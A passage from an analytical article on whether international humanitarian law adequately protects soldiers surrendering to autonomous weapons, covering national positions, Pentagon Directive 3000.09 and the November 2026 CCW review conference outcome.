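At the expert group's final session, the United Kingdom said that control over a weapon can come from many measures, of which direct human mechanisms are only one part. It warned against fixing responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life. It considers it critical that humans make the legal judgements, and its model for these is Article 57, under which attackers assess the expected effects of an attack and the military advantage they anticipate.

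This model fits incidental harm to civilians, which a commander can estimate before launch, better than it fits surrender. Attacking a soldier who has visibly surrendered is unlawful whatever the commander estimated. The British approach would cover him if its "measures of control" included a way to break off the attack, but the delegate did not specify one.

The United States relies mainly on Pentagon policy. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for weapons to complete an attack within the intended time and area or, if they cannot, to end it or ask an operator for further input. This requirement resembles the operating limits and link-loss defaults described earlier, but it does not address a soldier who surrenders while the weapon is within its limits.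 In the same year, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed draft articles for the expert group that built on existing humanitarian law.

Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. Such a ban would make rules on surrender to these weapons largely unnecessary. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but its vote does not show which safeguards it would accept.

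Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed formal treaty negotiations before the November conference. Austria argued that without a common text, many national interpretations could undermine the law. The dispute over whether a soldier can surrender to an aircraft is an example of this risk.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

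The CCW's parties held their five-yearly conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)). The talks ran into the early morning of 21 November and ended with a weaker compromise.

Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument. They can recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol, but the mandate does not oblige anyone to agree to one. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states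 to prohibit and which they can regulate.

Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Human Rights Watch used a different measure in September, counting 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement reported by A News. None of these majorities could overcome an objection in a body that decides by consensus.

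The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. This process will create no new duty to protect surrendering people before 2028, so the outcome changes little for a military buying drones in 2027. Any later protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

### Specific rules or existing law?

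Russia and Türkiye can point out that the protection of people hors de combat already applies to every weapon. A detailed rule also has drawbacks. If a treaty listed raised hands and white flags, a lawyer could argue that it did not cover crossed arms or a cardboard sign. If it required a particular sensor, that requirement might be outdated within a few years. Article 41 avoids both problems because its test is what an attacker should have recognised in the circumstances.

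That flexibility leaves weapon designers without answers they need years before anyone tries to surrender to the weapon. Article 41 does not specify whether the drone must be able to recognise a person who is surrendering, how late it must be able to break off an attack, or what it should do when it loses its communications link. Designers in different countries will answer these questions differently, and a court may consider them only after a death, if at all.

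In the December draft, states agreed to repeat the ban on attacking civilians, which is as old and as binding as the protection of surrendering soldiers. That also makes it hard to argue that the rule protecting surrendering soldiers need not be restated because it is already law.

Much of the dispute depends on whether existing law already requires an attacker who targets people to use a weapon that can spare those who surrender. If it does, a specific clause would add no new duty and would give legal reviewers a requirement to test weapons against. Otherwise, the clause would create a new duty, which Türkiye has said it will not accept from this text. States that believe the law already imposes this duty could say so in their military manuals without waiting for other states.

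A modest clause could require, without specifying the technology, that in any attack on people the weapon or its user can detect clear signs of surrender or incapacity and suspend the attack in time. This would close the gap left by "and/or" in the December draft, because a self-destruct timer alone would no longer be enough. It would still do little for an unconscious man whom no available sensor can distinguish from a soldier taking cover. Only a limit on where forces use such weapons, or a ban like the one the ICRC proposes, would help him.

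Negotiating the clause in the expert group, whose text lost provisions as the deadline approached, might produce a weaker duty than Article 41 already imposes, such as a duty to consider signs of surrender "where practicable". A state could then cite the newer wording in its defence. Switzerland told the group it would check whether the text preserved existing obligations "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". A sentence stating that nothing in the protocol reduces the protection of people hors de combat would meet part of that concern, and the protocol would then mention them explicitly.
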